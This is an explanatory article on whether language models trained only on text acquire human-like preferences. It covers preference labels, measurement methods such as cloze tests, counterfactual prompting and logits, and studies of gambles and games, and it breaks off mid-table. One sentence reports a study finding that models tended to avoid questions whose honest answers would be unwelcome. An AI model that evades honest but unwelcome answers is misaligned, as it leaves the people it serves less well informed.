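# Do language models trained only on text acquire human-like preferences?

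## What does it mean for a text-trained model to prefer an unlabelled option?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to follow a given text. Developers train it to predict enormous quantities of writing, and at that stage they don't give it labels showing which of two options people prefer. Even so, a model asked to choose between two described options often picks the one most people choose. Psychologists and economists increasingly use such models in place of human participants, so it matters in practice where this agreement comes from. Whether the model's choices count as preferences is partly a philosophical question.

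*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) presented pairs of short biographies to a broad sample of Americans and to OpenAI's model GPT-5.4, and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" In one pair, used only as an illustration, the first biography describes a married person with meaningful work and a household income of $124,000 who enjoys biking and restaurants, lives through stress and a failed adoption, and dies of pancreatic cancer at 79. The second describes a folk musician who grew up poor, tours with her siblings on $83,000 a year, never marries, and dies of meningitis at 73. The paper prints four summaries of the model's reasoning about this pair, and in all four the model chooses the married person's life. The prompt did not say what any person had chosen.

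Whether GPT-5.4 prefers the married life depends on how it arrived at its answer and on how much we mean by "prefers".

### How a text predictor comes to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write as

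ρ(x₀ … xₙ₋₁) = ∏ₖ ρ(xₖ | x₀ … xₖ₋₁)

where ρ is the model and xₖ is the token at position k. Their model, an early one called GPT-2, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. The aim is to imitate the text, both good and bad. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments and buggy code among the things that a model learns to imitate from internet text. A hotel review that ends "we should have stayed by the beach" is text to predict, and training doesn't reward the model for agreeing with it.

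Prediction turns into choice when the prompt stops at the right place. For one version of their test Abdel Haq and colleagues ended the prompt with the words "I prefer the life of the person in Option", so that the next token had to be "A" or "B". The answer is a prediction about how a sentence goes on. (How to read a preference off such predictions is a problem in its own right.)

A base model makes a poor assistant, since it continues text and does not reliably follow requests. Post-training covers everything developers do afterwards to turn it into one. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) distinguishes tuning to follow instructions, tuning to match human preferences, and tuning to reason step by step. The middle kind matters most here. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues used, people read four candidate texts and picked the best. The researchers then fitted a reward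 model, a second model that gives each text y a score r(x, y) in the context x, by raising the value of

e^r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ e^r(x, yᵢ)

for the text y_b that the person had picked. Finally they trained the language model to produce texts with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its pretrained self. About 5,000 human comparisons were enough to change the style of its writing; for summaries the team used 60,000. Each recorded pick is a preference label: a record, given to a model in training, of which option people preferred. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes the predominant way of aligning today's leading systems in just these terms, as training large models to predict human choice data.

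GPT-5.4 has been through post-training, so its choice between the two lives may reflect pretraining text such as novels and obituaries, the judgments of paid raters during post-training, or both. Abdel Haq and colleagues leave the share of each to later research.

### What is missing when an option is "unlabelled"

The word has at least three uses in the relevant literatures, and a study can satisfy one of them while failing another.

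In the sense relevant to the title question, an option is unlabelled if it comes with a description but no preference label, so the model never received people's choices as a training signal. Base models normally meet this condition, but not by definition. Korbak and colleagues, for example, attached scores from a reward model to the pretraining text itself, so a model trained that way receives information about human preferences from the start. A web page reporting that most respondents in a survey chose the longer life is a borderline case. The model learns to predict it like any other text, but for that one question the page functions almost like a label.

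Prompts can contain a different sort of label. Researchers often show a model a few solved examples before the real question, a practice known as few-shot prompting. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of how models judge written answers, gave example judgements to pretrained models but not to post-trained ones. Such examples can give away the preference being tested. If three sample answers all favour the cheaper product and the model's answer does too, the model may only be continuing the pattern.

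Economists use "unlabelled" in another sense. In a choice experiment, a survey that asks people to pick among options with varying features, a "labelled" option has an informative name. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from urban transport. The labelled version has columns headed Car, Bus and Subway, with travel times of 20, 30 and 15 minutes and costs of 20, 0.4 and 2 yuan. The unlabelled version heads the columns Option 1, Option 2 and Option 3 and lists the mode of travel with the other features. The change made little difference in the paper's own survey, where people's stated willingness to pay was slightly higher with the names as headings, but the paper also cites a Dutch study of cancer screening in which names drew attention away from the features. *The use of discrete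 choice experiments to inform health workforce policy* found that 20 of 27 studies used neutral headings such as "Job A" and "Job B".

Even a neutral option tag, the letter or name that marks an option, can bias a language model's choice, because "A" and "B" are tokens with their own frequencies in text. Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, offered models three strategies tagged A1, A2 and A3 and worth 5, 10 or 20 points. They ran all 36 arrangements of order and value so that a preference for a tag would not be mistaken for a preference for points. Among unperturbed models, smaller ones tended to be more sensitive to the tag.

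So the subject is models trained without preference labels. A proper test of them also leaves out example answers and informative tags.

### Predicting, choosing and preferring

Someone who reports that a language model "has human-like preferences" may be making any of three claims.

One meaning is that the model predicts what people prefer, so an observer can use its output to tell which of two options most people would take. Abdel Haq and colleagues set out to show this. They told GPT-5.4 to answer as an adult American, and they say their conjecture is not about whether models understand human preferences in any deep sense. They estimate that the model picks the majority's true favourite in 86 to 92 percent of story pairs, with standard errors of about 12 points.

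It could also mean that the model chooses as people do, with the same disagreements and inconsistency. GPT-5.4 does worse by this standard because it is much more consistent than the Americans it was compared with. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, their two answers correlated at only 0.49. The model's answers correlated at 0.83 when it was asked twice without step-by-step reasoning.

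Imitating the spread of people's choices can make a model worse at predicting one person's choice. Suppose 71 people in 100 pick life X over life Y, about the average split in the survey. A model that always picks X agrees with a randomly drawn person 71 percent of the time. A model that imitates the crowd, picking X in 71 percent of its answers, agrees with that person only about 59 percent of the time (0.71² + 0.29²). This helps explain the survey's most striking result, that GPT-5.4's choice predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does. Part of the advantage is lower noise, as the survey paper points out.

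The last claim is that the model has preferences of its own. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model carry out the one it picked. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them favoured questions that the researchers had designed to elicit the kind of text models produce when they are free to write anything. This last tendency has no obvious counterpart in a human survey, and the study compares models with one another, not with people. If these are preferences, a model can have them without predicting or copying anyone else's.

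A model can also match human choices without clearly having preferences of its own. A reward model outputs only a score predicting which text people will pick, and few people would say it has preferences. Similarly, a base model might be given the words "My favorite animal is the", one of the sentence openings in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). Its probabilities for "dog" and "octopus" might match how often people who write such sentences name each animal, but it would still be unclear whose favourite animal the sentence was about.

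How much the third claim asserts depends on what a preference is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, set out the main division. Behaviourists hold that preferences are constructs that redescribe behaviour, while mentalists hold that they are real phenomena behind it, as electrons are behind what physicists observe. On the behaviourist view, a model whose choices are regular enough has preferences, and there is nothing further to find out about whether it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentalists think that machines, like plants and institutions, may behave as if they ranked options while lacking the states of mind that would make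 the ranking a preference. Functionalists take a position between these two, on which a preference is whatever plays the right part in evaluating options and motivating action.

Most computer scientists adopt a thin reading of "preference", often explicitly. Wang and colleagues define preferences as dispositions to choose, to avoid questions about consciousness. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) grants that models have preferences "in some sense", because they reliably pick certain options. It then asks whether anything inside the model represents how favourable an option is to the model, as distinct from what the option is like. This is a more functionalist question, and regular choices alone cannot answer it.

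### Stated preference, revealed preference and human choice data

A stated preference is one that a chooser reports when the answer has no consequences for them. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice that does have consequences for the chooser. People's stated and revealed preferences often differ. Abdel Haq and colleagues give the example of someone who says that relationships matter more than income and then takes the better-paid job. They also say that choices can be a poor guide to preferences. People who think life is priceless forget to wear their seatbelts, and the extra pay in dangerous jobs reflects the preferences of the unusual people who take them. Their own survey collects stated preferences from both humans and the model.

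The distinction between stated and revealed preferences applies only partly to models. Wang and colleagues call their results revealed preferences because the model must do the task it picks. They don't use the term for an earlier experiment that only told a model it was controlling a runaway trolley. Requiring the model to do the task improves the design. But the method works on people because they give something up when they choose, and part of the dispute is whether a language model gives up anything by doing an hour's worth of alphabetical sorting. Nearly all the evidence a researcher can collect from a base model, which only continues text, is closer to stated preference.

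Human choice data, the standard for judging whether a model's preferences are human-like, are records of which option particular people chose from a known set. The survey of life stories yielded 31,272 such choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled a far larger collection, Psych-201, from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Some of its responses don't express preferences. In one experiment, people press a key to say whether "bunkpunk" is an English word, so predicting those key presses doesn't show that a model can predict what people want.

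Such records are also an imperfect guide to the preferences behind them. When people faced the same two lives a second time, they chose the same one 74 percent of the time on average. When Ziegler and colleagues each picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time on two of their tasks, compared with 25 percent by chance. No model can perfectly match individual answers that vary this much.

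### What a strict test would require

To show that text alone gives a model human-like preferences, a study would need to meet four conditions. The model must be a base model, because post-training could otherwise have produced the preference. The options must be new, since the training data may include a well-known experiment and its results. The prompt must contain no example answers. People must also have chosen between the same options; otherwise, the researcher can check only whether the model's answers look sensible.

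Three of the studies above show how hard it is to satisfy all four at once.

| Study | Base model | New options | No example answers | Human choices on the same options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdel Haq and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Binz and colleagues | Yes, beside post-trained versions | Not guaranteed | No | Yes |
| Roberts and colleagues | Not by design: "base model" there means the unperturbed copy | New wordings of known games | Yes | No, only published findings |

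Abdel Haq and colleagues took unusual care to keep their test novel. A research assistant wrote the stories by early November 2022, before language models were in wide use, and the team questioned GPT-5.4 before publishing any human results. They deliberately left out base models, reasoning that these may not respond to a two-way choice in a consistent and interpretable way. Binz and colleagues did test base models, but each of their transcripts records a whole experimental session, so when the model predicts a participant's tenth answer, its input includes the previous nine.

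Few studies meet all four conditions, mainly because two of them, using a base model and showing it no examples, are hard to satisfy together. A base model given only a question may reply with another question or with the rest of an imagined questionnaire. Showing it some answered examples is an easy fix, but it breaks the rule against examples. The alternative is to rewrite the question as an unfinished sentence, as *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* does with its favourite animals, but then the result can depend on how the sentence is worded. Even the label "base model" guarantees less than it used to, because the text developers now use for pretraining may include the output of earlier, post-trained models.

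## How is a preference measured in a model that only predicts words?

Researchers measure a language model's preferences in four main ways. They sample its answers, compare the probabilities of the option tags, compare the probability of a word such as "best" after each option, or use the raw scores behind those probabilities. These methods can give different results for the same model and question.

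One example, with invented numbers, can illustrate all of the measurement methods. A prompt offers two flats that have the same rent and differ only in their distance from the station. Option A is a forty-minute walk away, and option B is a ten-minute walk away. Nearly everyone would choose B.

### Sampling answers

The simplest method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly until the share of "B" replies stabilizes. This works even on commercial systems whose developers don't release the probabilities. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. They read the scores directly from the seven models with public weights. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, they asked each question between 20 and 50 times and counted the replies.

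Counting replies is a coarse way to measure a preference. A model that picks B with probability 0.97 will return twenty Bs in a row more than half the time, and when it does, it looks the same as a model that picks B with probability 0.999. Some replies also name neither option. After the cue "I choose Option", Meta's Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the option tags.

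Asking a model the same question repeatedly also doesn't show whether its answer depends on the exact text. Mohammadi's *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* gave models a choice between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common such swings are. But a researcher who asked any one of these versions a thousand times would have seen a steady result, because the distribution of answers changes only when the text does.

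### The cloze test

In a cloze test the researcher stops the prompt just before the answer and reads the probability of each tag as the next token. The model's choice is the option s with the highest

p(s | c)

where c is the context: here, the descriptions of both flats and then something like "The best option is". A single pass through the network gives the exact probabilities, so there is no sampling error.

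Some answer tags are more likely than others before the model has read anything about the options. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) defines a token's base-rate probability as its probability given only enough context to make clear what it stands for. The paper's example is a yes/no questionnaire about violence. If "yes" is generally more likely than "no", a model will look more violent when most of the violent answers are "yes", and rewording the questions so that most of the violent answers are "no" may reverse the finding.

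Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, measured the base rates of A, B, C and D with a multiple-choice prompt that contained no question and had the word "choice" in place of every answer. Averaged over all 24 orders of the tags, every model they tested favoured A. They then looked for the same bias on MMLU, a standard exam of 15,908 multiple-choice questions. Because the right answers are known, a bias towards the letter A can't be mistaken for a preference for the answer it labels. GPT-2, a base model, nearly always answered A, so it scored almost perfectly when A was right and almost zero otherwise. Two larger models, Mistral and Solar, had a milder bias, and in two Llama models the effect on accuracy was insignificant.

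Suppose a prompt without content gives tag A a probability of 0.69 and tag B 0.25, with the rest going to other tokens. Suppose also that the descriptions make the near flat (tag B) 1.5 times as strong a candidate for "best" as the far flat (tag A). Tag A then has a weight of 0.69 and tag B a weight of 0.25 × 1.5, or 0.375. Tag A gets about 65 percent of the total, so on the cloze test the model prefers the flat with the longer walk.

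### Counterfactual prompting

Counterfactual prompting moves the option into the prompt and keeps the measured word constant. The researcher writes "Option A is the", reads the probability of "best" as the next token, and does the same for option B. The choice is the option with the highest

p("best" | c, s)

Roberts and colleagues used this method to study strategic preferences. They argued that because the researcher measures the same word every time, its base rate is the same for every option and cannot bias the comparison. They likened the method to measuring a faint electrical signal across wires that all pick up the same noise. In the example, "best" might have a probability of 0.020 after option A and 0.030 after option B. Both probabilities are small because many other words could follow, but option B, the near flat, now ranks higher.

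Bayes' rule shows what has dropped out. If a model's probabilities were consistent across different word orders, then

p(s | c, "best") ∝ p("best" | c, s) × p(s | c)

The cloze test measures the left-hand side. Counterfactual prompting measures only the first factor on the right and omits p(s | c), which contains the base rate of the tag. With the invented numbers, comparing 0.020 × 0.69 with 0.030 × 0.25 again gives tag A 65 percent. A real model's probabilities may not satisfy the equation, so it explains the idea but doesn't guarantee that it works.

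One reason it might fail is that the tag is still in the prompt, where it can affect the next word. One of the tags Roberts and colleagues used was "A1", an old English expression for first-rate. A model could give "best" a high probability after "A1" however good or bad the strategy was. If the presence of "A" alone made "best" 1.6 times as likely in the flats example, the two readings would be 0.032 and 0.030, and the far flat would again have the higher reading.

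Moore and colleagues, who include all three members of the strategic-preferences team, tested the hypothesis that counterfactual prompting removes the bias and rejected it. The method weakened the link between a tag's base rate and accuracy in every model except Llama 3, and eliminated it in Mistral. They then rearranged the exam so that A was never the right answer. Random guessing on this version scores 25 percent, but Mistral scored 10.7 percent under counterfactual prompting, about what it would get by choosing A two thirds of the time and otherwise guessing among the other tags. Moore and colleagues still call the bias sufficiently mitigated in their abstract, which is hard to reconcile with that score.

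Counterfactual prompting also lowered accuracy on the ordinary exam, from 56 percent with the cloze test to 37 percent for Solar, and from 57 to 34 percent for Llama 3. The models could answer many questions correctly with the cloze test that they got wrong with counterfactual prompting. If the same is true of preferences, failing to find one with this method is only weak evidence that a model has none.

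### Controls for tags, words and fragile behaviour

Neither method removes the bias by itself, so the experiment has to be designed around it. Roberts and colleagues used 36 prompts with three strategies to rate in each, which gave 108 measurements per model. They paired each tag with each value equally often, so a bias toward "A1" adds scatter but can't produce a correlation between points and "best". They counted a model as having value-based preference, meaning that it rates options by their stated worth, if the correlation reached 0.3. This is a low threshold, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation.

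They then repeated everything with "worst" in place of "best". A model that follows value should find "worst" less likely as the points go up. This test reveals whether a tag makes both good and bad verdicts more likely. It doesn't reveal the "A1" problem, because a tag that suggests quality makes "best" more likely and "worst" less likely, just as higher points would. Only moving the tags around addresses that problem.

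For their games, Roberts and colleagues classified the model's preference by combining the results for the two words. The preference is strong if both words favour the same option and partial if only one gives a statistically significant difference. If the words favour opposite options, the model counts as indifferent. This scheme allows for a model that avoids one option without much liking the other, as people sometimes do. Its drawback, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the underlying statistical test can produce circular preferences.

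A preference might also depend on a quirk of one particular network. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, built a tool called PopulationLM to check for this. A language model is a network of numerical units, and dropout switches off a random selection of them. Researchers who use dropout to estimate a model's uncertainty normally draw a new selection for each answer, but PopulationLM keeps its selections. It typically makes 50 altered copies of a model, each with about a tenth of the units that dropout applies to switched off, and every copy answers every question. The researcher can then compare one copy's answers with each other, as a psychologist compares the answers of one participant.

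A behaviour that depends on only a few units should disappear in many of the copies. The team tested this on typicality, people's tendency to agree that some members of a category are better examples than others. The models' probabilities followed human typicality ratings, but the overall correlation was weaker across the copies than in the intact models, so a study of single models would have overstated it. At much higher dropout rates, above one half, the correlations disappeared. In the later work on strategies, Gemma and Llama 2 lost their value-based preference under dropout, while Solar and Mistral kept theirs.

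Surviving dropout shows that a tendency is robust, but not where it comes from. A deep-seated habit of answering "A" could also survive, so dropout doesn't replace moving the tags between options. Fifty copies of one network also aren't much like fifty people, and the team that built PopulationLM doesn't claim that the copies approximate a human group. A tiny p-value computed from them isn't evidence about any other model.

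### Reading the logits

The probabilities in all these methods come from logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, then

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The number τ, the temperature, is a setting that the user can often choose. At a low temperature the token with the highest logit almost always wins, while a high temperature evens out the chances.

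Buchanan and Foster point out that this is also a standard model of human choice. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and the person takes the option with the highest total. Let the total for option i be

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

where the εᵢ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below z is exp(−exp(−z)). Option i wins if εⱼ < εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ for every other option j. Hold εᵢ fixed for the moment. Because the draws are independent, the probability that all the others fall short is the product, over every j other than i, of

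exp(−exp(−εᵢ) · exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ))

Now let εᵢ vary. Its density is exp(−εᵢ) · exp(−exp(−εᵢ)), and the second factor is exactly what the product would contain for j = i, so it can join the product. Substituting t = exp(−εᵢ) reduces the average over all values of εᵢ to a simple integral:

P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(uᵢ/τ) gives the softmax formula. The result is the conditional logit model, which economists have used since Daniel McFadden's work in 1972.

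An economist has to infer people's utilities from their choices, but a researcher can read an open model's logits directly, and the only noise comes from sampling. (Human answers also contain noise, which needs a separate correction.) At a given temperature, the odds between two tags depend only on the gap between their logits. In the flats example, the 65 percent for tag A corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, tag A would get about 77 percent, even though the logits would be the same.

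Even reading a logit involves some decisions. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has seven entries that are equivalent to "A", ignoring spaces and capitals, and Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of all seven.

### Why the formula alone shows no preference

One objection is that every softmax output has this form, whatever the text is about. After "The capital of France is", a model gives "Paris" a higher logit than "Lyon", so by the same proof it has a random utility for Paris. A model that always answered "A" would fit just as well, with a high utility for the letter. Any set of positive choice probabilities on a single menu fits, because if we take their logarithms as utilities, softmax returns the same probabilities.

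Buchanan and Foster largely accept this. They note that the ranking within one prompt is transitive "by construction", and that the axioms they test are "not mechanical consequences" of the architecture. A logit belongs to a token in a particular prompt, whereas a preference concerns what the token stands for, so they link the two by assuming that a logit equals the option's utility times a scale that is the same in every prompt, plus a constant shared by every option in the menu.

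This assumption can fail, which makes the approach testable. If a model ranked flat A above flat B in one prompt, B above C in another, and C above A in a third, no set of utilities would fit. The models in the portfolio study rarely produced such cycles, but adding a plainly inferior third portfolio often changed the odds between the original two. Evidence for a preference therefore has to come from comparing prompts, and the proof provides a convenient scale for doing so.

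### Correcting for position

The simplest comparison between prompts is to swap the two options and ask again. Buchanan and Foster do this for every pair and then compute

corrected gap = ½ × (gap − mirrored gap)

where each gap is the logit of tag A minus the logit of tag B. Suppose the near flat carries tag A in the original prompt and the gap is 1.4. In the mirrored prompt the near flat carries tag B and the gap is 0.6, as in the cloze test above. Tag A wins both times, and someone who looked only at the winners would conclude that the model ignores the flats. But the corrected gap is ½ × (1.4 − 0.6) = 0.4 in favour of the near flat. The calculation treats each gap as a bonus for tag A plus or minus the preference for the near flat. Here the bonus is 1.0 and the preference is 0.4, which matches the factor of 1.5 built into the example, since exp(0.4) is about 1.5.

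The bonus combines the effects of the letter and its position, because tag A also comes first in both prompts. Moore and colleagues found that models favoured the letter A wherever it appeared. Buchanan and Foster used random tokens as tags and saw no meaningful difference, which suggests that position mattered more in their models. Varying tags and order separately, as Roberts and colleagues did, can distinguish the two effects.

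A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes the bonus is the same size in both versions of the prompt. If tag A gained more from coming first when it also named the better flat, the formula would count part of that gain as preference. Buchanan and Foster's checks give some reason to doubt the assumption, because the bonus varied with the portfolios on offer. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, it averaged 0.3 in the main set of questions and about −1.0 in sets drawn at random. Variation between questions is not a problem in itself, because the correction is made within each mirrored pair, but it makes a constant bonus within a pair a less safe assumption.

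The effect of position depends on how close the options are. Across the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster counted the pairs in which the model picked the same position before and after the swap.

| Type of choice | Share of pairs decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% (none of 1,260) |
| Higher return comes with higher risk | 14% |
| The two portfolios are about equally good by the model's own estimated utility | 42% |

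A model can therefore pass an easy test of its preferences and still make many of the hard choices based on the order of the options. Reasoning first did not help. When four of the models explained themselves before answering, the bias toward the first option grew in three of them (from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B) and reversed in the fourth, Qwen 3 8B. The three models also responded more strongly to the portfolios' returns after reasoning, but that response grew by less than the bias did.

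Swapping the options leaves the rest of the wording unchanged. Mohammadi tried to measure the influence of every piece of a prompt using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. The procedure starts with placeholders for all the words and restores the words one at a time. A word's credit is the average change in the log-odds of answering "A" when that word is restored, across every possible order of restoring the words. In one version of the flight question, the two prices and two travel times together accounted for only 11.2 percent of the credit for Muse Glimmer. The most influential piece was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer A or B.

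It is easy to read too much into that percentage, because it averages over many half-empty prompts that nobody would write. Removing a price or time from the complete question changed the answer several times as much as the credit assigned to it would suggest. Another of Mohammadi's results is more useful for judging ordinary studies. In the original wording, writing "costs only $200" made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight. Across 1,024 rewordings of the question, however, adding "only" raised that probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248, so a researcher who used a single prompt could have reported either effect.

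### Asking a base model

All these difficulties are worse for a base model. If it gives no sensible answer, it may lack the preference, or it may not have treated the prompt as a question.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, separated these possibilities for knowledge of English. One can compare the probabilities that a model gives to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is likely to come next. If the model's answers reflected its predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities. Hu and Levy ran four such comparisons on six models, with tasks that included choosing between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Measuring the probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as asking. The two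 methods agreed less the further the question was from plain next-word prediction.

Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure when asked does not prove it lacks the knowledge, since the question also tests whether it can report what it knows. The linguist Roni Katzir disagrees, arguing that a person who slips up may recover with more time, but a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. Hu and Levy reply that a model which fails a question can sometimes answer it after seeing a few examples or writing out its reasoning, which is hard to explain if the knowledge was missing. Their study is small, with three styles of question and no worked examples in the prompts. But five of the six models had already had some instruction training, so a pure base model is unlikely to do better on the questions.

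A measurement can use probabilities and still be indirect. In one of their indirect methods, Hu and Levy show the model two numbered sentences, ask which is better, and compare the probabilities of "1" and "2". A cloze test with option tags has the same structure, so the model must connect each tag with its description. GPT-2's habit of answering "A" may reflect a failure to make that connection. If so, it isn't evidence of what GPT-2 would favour in ordinary prose.

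A more direct test of preference would omit the tags and compare the probabilities of whole sentences, such as "We were glad to live ten minutes from the station" and the same sentence with "forty". But sentences have base rates too. Long ones are less probable than short ones, and people often leave the obvious unsaid. Roberts and colleagues suspected a similar effect in the PopulationLM paper when some models grew less certain about the most typical members of a category, since people rarely write that a sparrow is a bird. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by measuring the probability of a fixed word after each description, such as "glad" after "The flat was ten minutes from the station, and we were". This is counterfactual prompting again, in a form that a base model can treat as ordinary text. The descriptions can still bring associations of their own, so the researcher needs several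 wordings and a negative word such as "sorry" as a check.

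## Do models choose as people do when the options are gambles or games?

A few small open models tend to choose as people do in two well-known games, but the evidence that they learned this from text alone is weak. When the options are lotteries, larger commercial models usually choose differently from people, and the direction of the difference depends on the model.

Gambles and games suit such comparisons because a researcher can state exactly what each option pays, and economists have recorded human choices in them for decades. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave such tests to an early model in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), which is now mainly of historical interest. Many later studies tested commercial assistants, but Roberts and colleagues (first released in 2024, published at a workshop in 2025) tested open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor.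 They asked whether such models pick up strategic preferences from human language.

### Options worth 5, 10 and 20 points

Roberts and colleagues asked whether a language model could guide a robot that works alongside people. Someone who asks for help with a heavy box expects the helper to find a sensible way to lift it without detailed instructions, which works only if the two have similar preferences. The team began with the simplest preference they could test, a preference for more points over fewer.

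Each prompt gives the payoffs of three options and ends partway through a verdict, for example after "A1 is". The researchers used counterfactual prompting, with "best" and "worst" as the fixed words. The 36 prompts required 108 readings for each word, so running them on 50 altered copies of each model, made with PopulationLM, took 5,400 readings per word per model. The 19 models ranged from under 100 million to over 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

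Only five of the 19 rated the options by their points: Solar, Mistral, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2. Phi-2 then failed the check with "worst". Of the remaining four, Gemma and Llama 2 were the brittle ones, which lost the preference under dropout. (The paper's summary table marks the stability of these four the other way round, which contradicts its own caption and looks like a slip.)

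This part of the study has no human data but hardly needs any, since nearly everyone would take 20 points over 5. More surprisingly, 14 models failed. Some may have failed because of the method, since counterfactual prompting can miss things a model gets right on a cloze test.

Larger models tended to follow the points more closely. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to acquire value-based preference, though size alone isn't enough. They also report that larger models respond less to the tags, but the evidence is thin. The correlation with size was 0.39 among the unaltered models, and with 19 models a correlation at least that strong would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Among the altered copies it fell to 0.06. The team attributes this drop to dropout, which they say tends to disable the parts of a network that respond to tags. But dropout also adds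 noise, which would weaken almost any correlation. The models also differ in their training text and design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

### The air conditioner and the life support

The four models that passed both checks then played a disguised prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or betrays the other. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Mutual betrayal is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

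A model might recognise the usual prisoner's dilemma story from its training text, so Roberts and colleagues wrote two new stories. In the low-stakes story, two roommates share an air conditioner. In the high-stakes story, two people in space share a life support system. In both, using the machine counts as betrayal and leaving it off as cooperation.

| My choice | The other person uses it | The other person does not |
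|---|---|---|
| Use the air conditioner | I am warm | I am cold |
| Leave it off | I am hot | I am cool |
| Use the life support | I live 2 years | I live 10 years |
| Leave it off | I die tomorrow | I live 4 years |

Roberts and colleagues compare the models with people in Tokyo, who tended to cooperate when the stakes were low and to betray when they were high in a study by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2016). The models moved in the same direction. With the air conditioner, Solar, Mistral and Llama 2 strongly preferred to leave it off, while Gemma showed no clear preference. With the life support, all four leaned towards using it. Solar and Mistral showed this only through the word "worst", which they gave a higher probability after the option of going without the machine. They didn't give "best" a higher probability after the option of using it. Roberts and colleagues compare this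 to a person who doesn't want to shorten someone else's life but can't accept the risk of dying either.

However, the prompts supply part of the preference. The life-support story includes the sentence "I want to live as long as possible." A model that had learned nothing about whether people want to live could still match that goal to the option that offers more years, so this story partly tests reading comprehension.

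The air-conditioner story also states a goal, "I want to be cold", but here the models went against it. Using the machine is the only way to end up cold, and it leaves the speaker better off whatever the roommate does, so following the stated goal can't explain the result. Concern for the roommate might, but the models may instead have been influenced by the word "cool", which expresses approval as well as temperature, or by widely published advice to save electricity by leaving the air conditioner off. A story about another shared machine, with a neutral word in place of "cool", would test these two alternatives.

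The two stories differ in more than the size of the stakes. One is about comfort and a roommate, and the other is about death and a companion in space. The Tokyo study, by contrast, measured how the same individuals' behavior changed as the stakes in economic games changed. Nobody has reported what people choose in the two new stories, so the experiment can show at most that models and people shift in the same direction, not whether they cooperate equally often.

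Roberts and colleagues' own results give little support to their conclusion that models with a stable value-based preference tend to cooperate as people do. Llama 2, one of the brittle models, showed the same pattern as Solar and Mistral in both stories. The 15 models that failed one of the earlier checks never played, so we don't know whether they would have done the same.

### The traveller's dilemma

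The second game comes from the economist Kaushik Basu (1994). An airline breaks identical antiques belonging to two travellers and asks each of them separately to claim between $2 and $100. If the claims match, the airline pays each traveller that amount. If they differ, the traveller who claimed less receives that lower claim plus $2, and the other receives the lower claim minus $2.

Compare a claim of $100 with one of $99:

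| The other traveller claims | I claim $100 and get | I claim $99 and get |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $101 |
| $99 | $97 | $99 |
| q, where q is $98 or less | q − 2 | q − 2 |

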